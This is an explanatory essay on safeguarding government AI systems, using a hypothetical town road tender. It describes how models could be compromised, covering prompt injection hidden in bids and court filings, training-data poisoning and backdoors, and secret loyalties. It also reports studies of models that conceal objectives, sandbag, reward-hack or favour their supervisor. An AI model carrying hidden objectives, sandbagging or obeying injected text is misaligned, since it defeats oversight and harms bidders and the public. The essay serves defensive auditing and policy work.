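1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor and issues a certificate that allows anyone to check signatures made with that key. The machine's owner should not be able to read the key.
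2. When the machine starts, it takes a fingerprint of each important piece of software before running it. Engineers call this measurement.
3. The measured software loads the model's weights and takes their fingerprint too.
4. The town's auditor sends the machine a random number. The processor returns a report containing the fingerprints and that number, signed with its key. The random number prevents the host from reusing a report from a day when the right model was running.
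5. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those the developer published for the version the town tested.
6. The report also includes a new encryption key, and only the protected part of that machine can decrypt what the town encrypts with it. The town sends the proposals encrypted this way. Otherwise the host could get a perfect report from one machine and have a different machine mark the bids.

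A large model may run on many processors, including the graphics processors that do most of the calculation, and the auditor needs evidence from all of them. The protected part of each machine also hides the text from the host's administrators, so the host can't read it or hand it to a foreign court. Attestation therefore limits the host's power to read as well as its power to substitute, but the host can still shut the machines down.

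A valid report proves which software and weights the machine was running. The developer can publish a fingerprint of the weights without revealing them, so the method works for secret models as well as open ones. But the fingerprint doesn't show whether the marks are fair. A model that had learned to give Firm B six extra points would pass every check if it was the version the town had approved.

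The contractor's added line about depots could also pass the check, because the system prompt reaches the model with each request, after the machine has measured its software. To catch the added line, the town would need software that refuses any prompt whose fingerprint is not on an approved list, and the auditor would have to confirm that the machine was running that software.

Apple has used a version of this since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone sends a request only to a server whose software matches an entry in a public log, and Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it. The phone makes the check automatically, which is an advantage over an auditor who checks once a year. But Apple designs the processors, writes the software and runs the service, so customers still have to trust that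 it built the key and the measurement properly.

### When the host is the suspect

These protections are weaker against someone who can open the machine. Academic researchers have shown that a person with physical access and fairly cheap equipment can defeat some of them, in certain cases by extracting the key that signs the reports. Anyone with such a key can put a valid signature on a false report of what software is running. Chip makers generally answer that they did not design the feature to withstand physical attacks.

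Many customers can tolerate this weakness because they mainly fear hackers who break in over the internet or a dishonest administrator working remotely. A government that suspects the host itself is in a worse position, because the host owns the building, employs the guards and can be alone with the machines for months. The host also has the most to gain from a false report. If it faked one, the town's auditor would still see the correct fingerprints and a valid signature.

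The town could require that nobody open the machines without its own inspector present, and put seals and cameras on them. Attestation would then depend partly on physical guarding. The town would also have to trust the processor's manufacturer. The main suppliers of server processors that support attestation are American, so a government that wants protection from American orders may still be relying on an American company's certificate.

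### Testing the model from outside

If the host offers no attestation, the town can send requests and study the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a customer who pays for a particular model, for example one with 70 billion weights, and suspects that the provider is using one with 8 billion. The auditor sees only text. A good test must rarely accuse an honest provider (a false positive), rarely miss a substitution (a false negative), and still work when the provider tries to evade it.

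It is difficult to tell from the text a model produces which model a provider is running, because honest providers run the same model in different ways. They can change its temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more or less random. They can also add a default system prompt or discourage the model from repeating itself. Each of these adjustments alters the text slightly, as switching to a different model would.

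*API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a test for providers that substitute a cheaper model for only a fraction of requests. It uses the model the customer is supposed to be getting to calculate how surprising each answer is, meaning how improbable that model finds the words. It then subtracts the surprise of a typical answer at the same temperature and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much honest answers vary:

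excess surprise = (surprise of this answer − typical surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose typical answers have a surprise of 300 with a standard deviation of 20. An answer with a surprise of 380 is four standard deviations above normal, which would be very unusual for the right model.

The test depends on the pattern across many answers. A different temperature or system prompt shifts the whole batch, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stay unusual at any temperature. If a provider substitutes 10% of 200 answers, and those 20 average three standard deviations too surprising, the batch average rises by only 0.3 standard deviations. A small change in settings could raise it by the same amount, so the 20 unusual answers are better evidence of substitution than the average is.

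*API-TAIL* reports that rival tests had zero power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests when they had to tolerate the same honest settings. A town using one of these tests would have missed the substitution every time.

False positives also matter. If a test flagged an honest host 1% of the time and the town ran it daily, it would raise three or four false alarms a year, and officials would soon learn to ignore it.

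Even a very good test of this kind has two serious limits for a government. First, the auditor needs the right model's probabilities to calculate the surprise. These are easy to get for an open model such as Apertus, but for GPT-6 Astra the auditor would need OpenAI's help. Second, the tests are designed to catch a provider that cuts costs over many requests, whereas a host that wanted to help Firm B would need to substitute a model only once. If the road tender were one of 10,000 requests, the chance of examining it would be 2% if the auditor checked 200 at random, and zero if the auditor sent only its own test questions.

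Rerunning the saved proposals on a trusted copy of the model would be more useful here because it tests the decision in dispute. The town might use the same check to catch an edited prompt. The check requires a copy that the suspected host does not control.

### Should the government own the machines?

A French National Assembly committee of inquiry concluded in July 2026 that dependence on foreign technology had "vassalised" the country. According to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*, the committee put public spending on software from non-European suppliers at about 1.5 billion euros a year. It criticised entrusting the national health data platform to Microsoft and praised the gendarmerie, which began moving to free software in the 2000s and now has Microsoft Office on fewer than 2% of its workstations.

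The strongest argument for national hosting is that it reduces exposure to orders from abroad. A French company with no American business is much harder for a US court to reach and less vulnerable to US sanctions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have about 70% of the European cloud market, according to Cybernews, so a decision in Washington could affect many European governments at once.

Buying a local service from an American company gives less protection. Milward told the British MPs that Microsoft offers a version of its cloud that can run disconnected for a time for certain types of work, and that the company would defend government customers in American courts. That version would help a town finish its tender after a sudden cut-off. But Microsoft remains under US law, and a system that receives no updates gradually becomes less secure.

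Supporters of national hosting also tend to overlook that it can weaken a check on ministers. A minister who wants to read the bids or swap the model has to get past a foreign host's lawyers, who work for someone else, but may be able to dismiss the director of a state-owned data centre. Microsoft's decision about the Israeli defence ministry, which many people would call foreign interference, was also a host's refusal to let a powerful customer break its rules. A host inside the same ministry would have been much less likely to refuse.

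Supporters of national hosting can reply that a foreign company is poorly placed to protect a country's constitution. It can leave, change its terms or put its own government first, and the country's citizens don't elect its board. A domestic host at least answers to domestic courts and auditors. This argument is good where those bodies are independent and have the right to inspect the machines. Where courts and auditors are weak, national hosting removes one of the few outsiders who could refuse the government's demands.

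The choice should therefore depend on whom a country has more reason to fear. For the ICC, that was plainly the US government. In Albania, the suspicions about tenders concern domestic officials and businessmen. Moving Diella from a foreign cloud to AKSHI's own machines would not address those suspicions, and it would make the agency both host and operator. SKAI already has a version of this problem, because its host, Kazakhtelecom, belongs to the fund whose board SKAI sits on.

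A country can keep the machines within its borders without giving them to the ministry that uses the system. A separate public body could own them, send the attestation reports directly to the national auditor and keep a spare copy of the approved weights elsewhere. A law could forbid this body to change the software on a minister's order alone. Albania's Constitutional Court wants a way to suspend a public AI system if someone may have manipulated its data, and an independent body could do this within minutes on a judge's order. If AKSHI owned the machines, the judge would have to rely on AKSHI to switch them off.

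## Can a model carry an instruction its overseers cannot see?

Remote attestation won't help if the weights already contained a hidden instruction when the town approved them, or if an instruction arrives later inside a bidder's proposal.

A covert instruction is an intentional direction that shapes the system's output and is hidden from the people entitled to oversee it. The model learned the six extra points it gives Firm B from past officials' marks. Nobody intended them, so they are a bias and not a covert instruction, although they hurt Firm A just as much.

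### Four places to hide an instruction

| Where it sits | Who could put it there | Best evidence that it works | In the road tender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A submitted document | Any bidder | Experiments with AI reviewers, with mixed results | Firm B's proposal contains hidden text asking for a high mark |
| Training data | Anyone whose text the developer or contractor trains on | Experiments on fairly small models | Planted web pages teach the base model to favour B |
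| The system prompt | An administrator or a contractor's employee | Public incidents, including Grok's | An employee adds the line about depots |
| The weights | The developer, or a contractor who runs the training | Experiments in which researchers built in the behaviour themselves | The contractor trains the model to mark B up on a private signal |

The table runs from the least access to the most, but the evidence is strongest for the system prompt. Developers train models to follow the prompt, so a model will usually obey an added line, as Grok users saw in May 2025. Such a line is plain text and stays hidden only because few people are allowed to read the prompt.

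The evidence for instructions hidden in documents is the second strongest, because hidden text has had large effects in some tests and none in others. Researchers have also built hidden behaviour into model weights many times, though in their own models and for study. The evidence is weakest that an outsider could do this by planting text in training data, because most of the experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

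### Text addressed to the software

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. The researchers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026). A person reading one of these papers would not notice the instructions, but a program that extracted the text would pass them to the model along with everything else. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the document as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart.

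Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) found 18 such papers on a website where researchers post work before peer review. Most of the hidden passages asked for a positive review or a recommendation to accept the paper. Three dictated which strengths the review should praise and which trivial weaknesses it should mention. The journal Nature also counted 18 papers, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Lrytas' *Nematomas sakinys PDF faile gali apgauti DI* (2026).

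Some authors defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin convincingly replies that a real trap would contain an instruction that exposes the reviewer without helping the author, and the passages he found all helped the author. He also thinks the true number of cases is higher, because authors could hide text in the version they send to a journal and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

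The effect depends a lot on how the reviewer words the request. Lin cites an earlier experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In his own tests, hidden text made no difference when he explicitly asked the model for a negative review or critical comments.

A bidder could do the same. Firm B loses the road tender by two points under the approved system prompt, so three more points would win it the contract. If the scores in the experiment Lin cites were out of ten, the rise in that experiment would be worth about 13 of the 50 points for the proposal. The town's version history would show no edit, because the instruction arrived with the bid.

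Still, this is a risky way to cheat. The contractor's employee can delete a line from the prompt after half an hour, but B's proposal stays in the town's files under B's name, and a rival's lawyer may ask to see it. Other bidders would face a greater risk if hidden text got into a standing record, such as the business files Diella is to manage, because it could then affect every tender B enters.

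B could also hide false facts, such as a list of roads it never built. Mondaq's *AI Prompt Injections* describes a study of nearly 200,000 real résumés, about 1% of which contained hidden text aimed at screening software. More than 90% of those cases involved invented skills, jobs or credentials, or copied job descriptions, which suggests that hiding false facts may be more common than hiding instructions. That leaves fewer than 200 résumés with an actual instruction. A filter that looks only for commands would miss most of the rest.

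### Hidden text in Brazilian courts

Brazil has documented attempts to manipulate a government AI system with hidden text. In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas fined two lawyers 84,200 reais, about $16,000, over hidden text in a worker's claim against his employer. The text was an instruction for any AI system to respond to the claim superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. Galileu, an AI tool that Brazil's labour courts use, flagged and blocked the suspicious content, according to O Dia's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem* (2026). The judge wrote that the aim was to make an AI system produce either a weak defence for the employer or a compromised draft judgment.

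The lawyers denied this and said they wanted to protect their client from improper use of AI. The bar association suspended both, then lifted one suspension after a technical check failed to confirm that this lawyer had handled the electronic file, according to Centrum.cz's *Advokátky schovaly do soudního spisu tajný příkaz pro soudní AI*. A town that found hidden text in B's proposal could also struggle to identify who added it, since it might have been a consultant who formatted the document and told no one at the firm.

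On 20 October, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice fined three lawyers whose appeal contained concealed commands and referred them to the bar association and federal prosecutors (Charlotin, 2026, *How AI Manipulations Could Reshape Legal Advocacy*). The fine was 20,000 reais, according to Centrum.cz. The court stressed that a failed attempt is not automatically less serious than a successful one.

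These reports describe attempts that somebody caught, so they are of little use for estimating how often hidden text succeeds. Galileu also had a filter designed to catch hidden text, and officials who use AI unofficially may have no such protection. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) warned that evaluators in US federal agencies may be using public chatbots to summarise and compare bids without telling the bidders. If a town's evaluator did this, the town could not check which instructions the chatbot had received or whether anything had screened the proposals first.

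### Two hundred and fifty documents

Hidden text in a proposal affects the model only while it reads that proposal, whereas text in the training data can change the model's weights, and that change is then present wherever the model is used.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which reported the largest experiment of this kind up to that point. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The researchers chose a harmless behaviour, in which the model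 would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicates noticeably worse text.

The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but poisoning it took no more documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

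Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A contractor therefore can't count on a large set of honest examples to dilute a few bad ones.

Souly and colleagues left two large questions open. They did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a base model into a useful assistant, though they found that more training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. They also did not establish whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. Adding a few plausible points to one firm's proposals is subtler than producing gibberish, which is easy to learn and notice, and they did not measure how many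 documents it would take.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers had already studied whether hidden behaviour survives safety training, though they trained the behaviour into the model directly. They built models that wrote secure code under one condition and code with security flaws under another, the trigger. They then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning the models on good examples, rewarding helpful and harmless answers, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. None of this reliably removed the backdoor, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With the trigger present, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

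In some settings, training on provocative prompts made the models better at recognising their exact trigger, so prompts that merely resembled it were less likely to set off the behaviour. An inspector who relied on such prompts would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

*Sleeper Agents* is often cited as proof of more than it tested. The researchers put the backdoor in on purpose, so the result doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own or that any developer has released such a model. The models it tested are also old now, and later results on whether backdoors survive are mixed.

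*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests made it comply with such requests more than 90% of the time when a trigger was present. The poisoned examples numbered 90 in a full set of 24,500. But further training on clean preference ratings deactivated the backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, got the opposite result and answered one of the questions that Souly and colleagues had left open. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training text of three models, then trained each one by a clean process as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command the attacker had chosen. Their attacker knew nothing about the model's design or its later training. The table gives the share of test prompts with a trigger on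 which the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size (weights) | First type of trigger | Second type of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Preference training hardly changed these rates. The result may differ from that in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* because the clean data there covered the behavior the backdoor triggered. That backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, which the preference data taught it to refuse. Hu and colleagues' preference data was also about safe answers, but their backdoor concerned computer commands. If this explanation is right, a developer's safety training would probably not remove a backdoor from a procurement system, because it is unlikely to include examples about marking road repair bids fairly.

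Two qualifications apply to the numbers from Hu and colleagues. An attacker with 32 attempts is much more likely to succeed than an attacker with one, and a town will usually have each proposal marked once. Also, poisoning 0.1% of their training text takes about 100 million tokens, whereas the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues came to 420,000. When Hu and colleagues used only about 500,000 tokens of poison, the success rate of their largest model fell but stayed above zero. So the effect of a small amount of poison can survive later training, but the high rates in the table required far more poison.

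Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. On prompts without a trigger, the poisoned agents ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and their general ability matched that of clean models. The success rate also rose with model size, which is worrying because commercial models are much larger than 4 billion weights, although three data points are not much to extrapolate from.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which reviews research for a US government programme on backdoors, describes an earlier study that is closer to the case of a favoured bidder. Poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training text had lasting effects for three of four aims, and one of the three was to change what the model presents as true. Raising a firm's reputation seems nearer to that aim than to producing gibberish or computer commands.

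### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A 2025 discovery called subliminal learning suggests that an inspector may not be able to find a bias planted in training examples just by reading them.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment, which Cloud and colleagues devised. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without showing it the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

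This could matter to the town because contractors often use one model to generate training examples for another. If the contractor's teacher model was instructed to favour firms with a depot, its examples might pass on some of that preference even if none of them mentioned a depot. Nobody has shown this for bids, and the published tests mostly concern preferences for animals.

Later experiments have confirmed the effect but found that its strength varies. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested three open models and found the effect nearly absent in one. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary sentences faithfully instead of listing numbers, and two of five traits passed strongly to the student. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that a trait that reached the first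 student could persist, though it slowly weakened, as each student taught the next.

Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. It appeared when they fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small add-on and leaves the base model's weights unchanged, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning and 50.4% afterwards, but only 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt they had used in training.

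Their evidence is good, but it should not reassure a town much. LoRA is popular because it is cheap, so a contractor on a small budget may well choose it. The contractor would probably also train the model with the system prompt that the town later uses. The effect was strongest under those conditions. A town could lower the risk by insisting on human-written examples, which its thousand past tenders already provide.

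### A backdoor that no test can find

In all of these experiments, a better test might have found the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases no practical test can detect a backdoor.

In one hypothetical case, a bank hires a company to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loan applications. The bank tests the classifier and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

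The first of the paper's two main results applies to any classifier. A tester who can submit inputs and see the answers, but can't look inside, cannot in a realistic amount of computing time find even one input on which the classifier with the backdoor differs from the clean one. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a digital signature, the technique that protects online banking. Only the holder of the key can produce an input that sets off the backdoor, just as only the holder of a signing key can sign a message.

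In the second result, the company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient test can detect the backdoor in the resulting classifier, even if the tester has the weights, the training data and those random numbers. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved.

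The second result may not apply to the language models that governments use. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two simple training methods, one of which produces a network with a single hidden layer. Large language models have many layers, and developers train them differently. The first result is more general, but it covers only testers who can't see the weights, so a town with access to them might find something odd. Both results concern classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers, whereas a language model writes text, though this difference matters less when the text is a mark out of 50.

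These gaps do not prove that models are safe. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that Draguns and colleagues (2024) have since shown how to write a hidden check directly into a model's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that backdoors of their first type can survive further training by the customer.

Kaneko's result limits what an attacker can do with poisoned data alone. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 labelled examples to teach a model which inputs should set off a backdoor. An inspector with 1,000 such examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger about as well. A pattern too hard for the inspector to learn this way would also be too hard for the attacker's model, so an attacker who works only through the labels on training examples can't have the one-sided advantage that a secret key gives in cryptography.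 Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and no setting produced a backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

But the inspector needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which an attacker has good reason to withhold, and Kaneko's proof doesn't show how to get them. The proof does suggest that a government should worry most about a developer or contractor who controls the whole training process, because they might be able to create the strongest kind of backdoor. An outsider can't do that by planting documents.

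### Secret loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, a far greater danger than three extra points in a road tender. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts at strategic planning, weapons development and hacking. One of its main concerns is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of one person or group across many situations.

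The argument in the summary *AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an illegal order, delay it, or warn someone. If AI systems take over enough of these people's work, a ruler no longer needs their consent. The systems might openly obey whoever heads the institution, which would already be dangerous. If they had secret loyalties, the institution would not know whom they served. An army could test its new systems, find that they followed the chain of command, and discover only during a coup that they served someone else.

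Davidson and his co-authors think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI. They recommend that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. The second recommendation would also help in ordinary procurement. If the town used models from two suppliers to mark each proposal, B would need a hidden advantage in both models, and a large gap between the marks would give the official a reason to read the proposal.

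The first objection is that a narrow trigger is very different from a general loyalty. In the backdoor experiments, researchers taught a model one kind of response to one kind of signal. A model that served a would-be dictator would have to work out what helped that person in situations its trainers never foresaw, and behave normally the rest of the time. Nobody seems to have demonstrated this in a system as capable as those the report discusses. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) studies a more limited version, in which a private condition makes a model more likely to favour a particular actor.

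This objection is strong against the coup scenario, at least for now, but it gives little reason to think a procurement system is safe. A firm that wants road contracts only needs the model to give its bids a few extra points in the right tenders, and the model can do that without understanding the firm's interests in every situation.

There is also some evidence that models can favour a person's interests broadly without any special training. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight leading models recommended investments for a fictional company. The models favoured options that benefited the chief executive they reported to, although nobody had told them to. The reporting relationship was in the text they received, so this is not a secret loyalty. But a prompt that merely names the mayor as the system's supervisor might tilt recommendations towards what suits the mayor,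 and an auditor who searched that prompt for an improper instruction would find none.

Another objection is that insiders may talk. Building a broad and well-hidden loyalty into a major model would probably take several people to prepare the examples, run the training and test the result. Any of them could go to the police or the press, and large AI companies have many employees who take safety seriously. This makes a conspiracy at a big developer risky, though less so if AI systems do more of the training work. The objection has little force at a small contractor, where one employee with control of the fine-tuning data could add 90 bad examples without telling anybody.

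### Has it happened to a government?

Critics of the secret-loyalty argument can also point out that there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a backdoor or secret loyalty in the training data or weights of any government's system. The US government's warning in court about a poisoned version of Claude concerned a future risk. But there are confirmed cases of hidden instructions in submissions. The Brazilian courts confirmed that people had submitted such instructions aimed at a public AI system, and at least some of these attempts failed.

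The lack of known cases should lower one's estimate of the danger only slightly. Few governments have the weights and training records needed to check for a backdoor, and victims would not notice one that worked as intended. AI systems have also held official roles for only a short time, mostly with little real power.

A better reason to think such cases are rare is that corrupt officials have easier methods. An official who wants Firm B to win can write a depot requirement into the tender rules, tell B what Firm A has bid, or add a line to the system prompt. None of these takes skill in machine learning. The prosecutors investigating AKSHI's tenders allege rigged criteria, cash and threats. Backdoors would become more attractive if a government closed off these simpler routes and therefore relied on the model's marks.

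## Could an inspector find a hidden instruction?

Suppose the town has blocked the simpler ways of influencing the model's marks. Before relying on those marks, it hires an inspector to check whether the contractor, or anyone else, has trained the model to favour Firm B. The inspector's options depend on what the contractor and the developer agree to hand over.

### Three levels of access

| Access | What the inspector can do | Use in the road tender |
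|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Send proposals and questions, and read the marks and replies | Mark the same proposal under different firms' names |
| The weights | Also examine the model's internal calculations, alter them, train the model further and compare it with the base model | Isolate what the contractor's fine-tuning changed |
| The weights and the training data | Also search the examples the model learned from | Find a batch of examples in which B's marks are oddly high |

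If a town rents a commercial model over the internet, an inspector can usually only ask the model questions and read its answers. With an open base model such as Apertus, the inspector can also examine the weights and most of the training data, provided the contractor hands over its fine-tuned weights and the examples used to train them.

An inspector who has a model's weights can study its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates while processing text. Some patterns in these numbers may accompany particular behaviour, such as deceptive answers. But the patterns are hard to interpret, and more access has not always led to better results.

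### Anthropic's auditing game

Researchers can measure how well inspections work only if they know what there is to find. In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model, and other teams try to discover it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The planted objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how developers score answers instead of giving good ones. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective.

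*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, asking the model directly did not work under realistic conditions, but a tool that breaks activations down into interpretable features could recover the objective. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs little access. They had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned to hide when answering.

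The success rate of three out of four is encouraging, but the game included no models with nothing hidden in them, so it could not show how often a team would wrongly report finding something.

In July 2025 Anthropic had AI agents play the same game. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that a single agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the rates may overstate the agents' ability.

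Another of Anthropic's agents had an easier job because researchers told it which behaviour to look for. It built a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The town's inspector could also name a suspicion in advance, for example that the model favours firms with a depot. But the agent failed mostly on subtle or rare behaviours, and adding a few points in an occasional tender would be subtle and rare. A third agent searched without a named suspicion and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

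### What automated auditors miss

For AuditBench, a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, giving each one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained each version not to admit to its behaviour. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

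With ordinary chat, a correct answer was among the ten guesses in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many openings, and the suspect model continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. On the models hardest to audit, the average across all tools was 22.2%.

Tools that need access to the model's weights did worse than the best tools that don't. One tool that needs the weights nudged the activations towards honesty, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. The nudged models often reported faults they did not have, which led the investigator to follow false leads. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might use the same tools better.

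One behaviour in AuditBench resembles favouritism towards a bidder. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this in ordinary chat, and none of the tools that use the weights helped. The investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models when it used a tool that had the model write the user's messages. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies. The town's inspector could have the model write likely bids and check which names recur.

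*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports less success in auditing its own models, which favoured one politician under a narrow condition. None of the five question-and-answer methods ever detected the loyalty when the auditor did not know who benefited, even if the auditor knew the condition. When the auditor knew the beneficiary but not the condition, no method succeeded in more than 17% of attempts on any model.

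A procurement inspector at least has a list of likely beneficiaries, the firms that bid. In the same paper, auditors who knew both the beneficiary and the condition tested the suspicion by repeating their questions with other politicians' names. Their methods drew out loyal behaviour in 18% of attempts for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for the others. The inspector would still have to guess the condition, and the number of combinations to test soon becomes very large.

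If the inspector has the weights, comparing the contractor's model with the base model narrows the search. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that fine-tuning changes are concentrated in a small part of the difference between the two sets of weights, which makes a planted behaviour easier to isolate. This comparison could expose something the contractor added, but it would miss anything the developer had put into the base model, because that would be in both models.

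### How often do inspectors accuse an innocent model?

The best evidence comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute. AuditBench can't answer the question well, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the investigator gets ten guesses. The UK study gave inspectors five models. Two were sandbagging, which means performing below their real ability under certain conditions. The other three weren't sandbagging but had harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives.

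In 160 person-hours, the inspectors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging, partly because the quirks looked suspicious. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, they got two of the five right, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

The game involved one group of inspectors and very few models, so Taylor and colleagues do not offer a general error rate. Their planters also tried to fool the inspectors, as a dishonest contractor might, which may make the models harder to classify than ones that went wrong by accident.

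They found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct example of the task restored its full performance, which could be useful even when an inspection fails. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A town might fine-tune its model on fairly marked proposals whether or not the inspector has found anything, though nobody seems to have tested this on bids.

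### Two calculations for the town

The inspector can also look for favouritism directly in the marks. Suppose that the model gives a firm undeserved points in one file out of 500, and that the inspector would recognise this on sight. A randomly chosen file then has a 499 in 500 chance of looking normal. The chance that 300 such files all look normal is

(499/500)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

So the inspector would miss the favouritism about 55% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take about 1,500 files, because (499/500)¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The town has 3,000 old proposals, which is enough. But if the inspector noticed the favouritism in only half of the files where it occurred, the effective rate would be one in 1,000, and the test would need about 3,000 files.

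If a test finds no favouritism in any file, the highest rate of favouritism it cannot rule out with 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of files. For 300 files, this is 1%.

Random sampling works well for finding favouritism that is rare but obvious, but a name-swap test works better for finding a slight, widespread bias. The inspector takes 200 proposals and makes two copies of each, identical except that one carries Firm A's name and the other Firm B's. The model marks each copy in a separate request. Suppose 160 pairs get equal marks, and in the other 40, Firm B's copy scores higher 30 times and Firm A's 10 times.

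If the model were neutral, each unequal pair would be like a coin toss. The probability of at least 30 heads in 40 tosses is about one in 900, so chance is a poor explanation for B's advantage.

This figure holds only if the inspector suspected B before seeing the marks. An inspector who would have found a tilt towards A equally suspicious should double the figure. An inspector who ran the same test on 50 firms would have about a 5% chance of getting at least one result this extreme from a neutral model.

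The inspector also has to swap the other clues to B's identity, such as the depot's address, or the test may show no difference. The count doesn't measure the size of each advantage, so the inspector should also report the average difference in marks, since three points decided the road tender.

### When the trigger is missing from the test files

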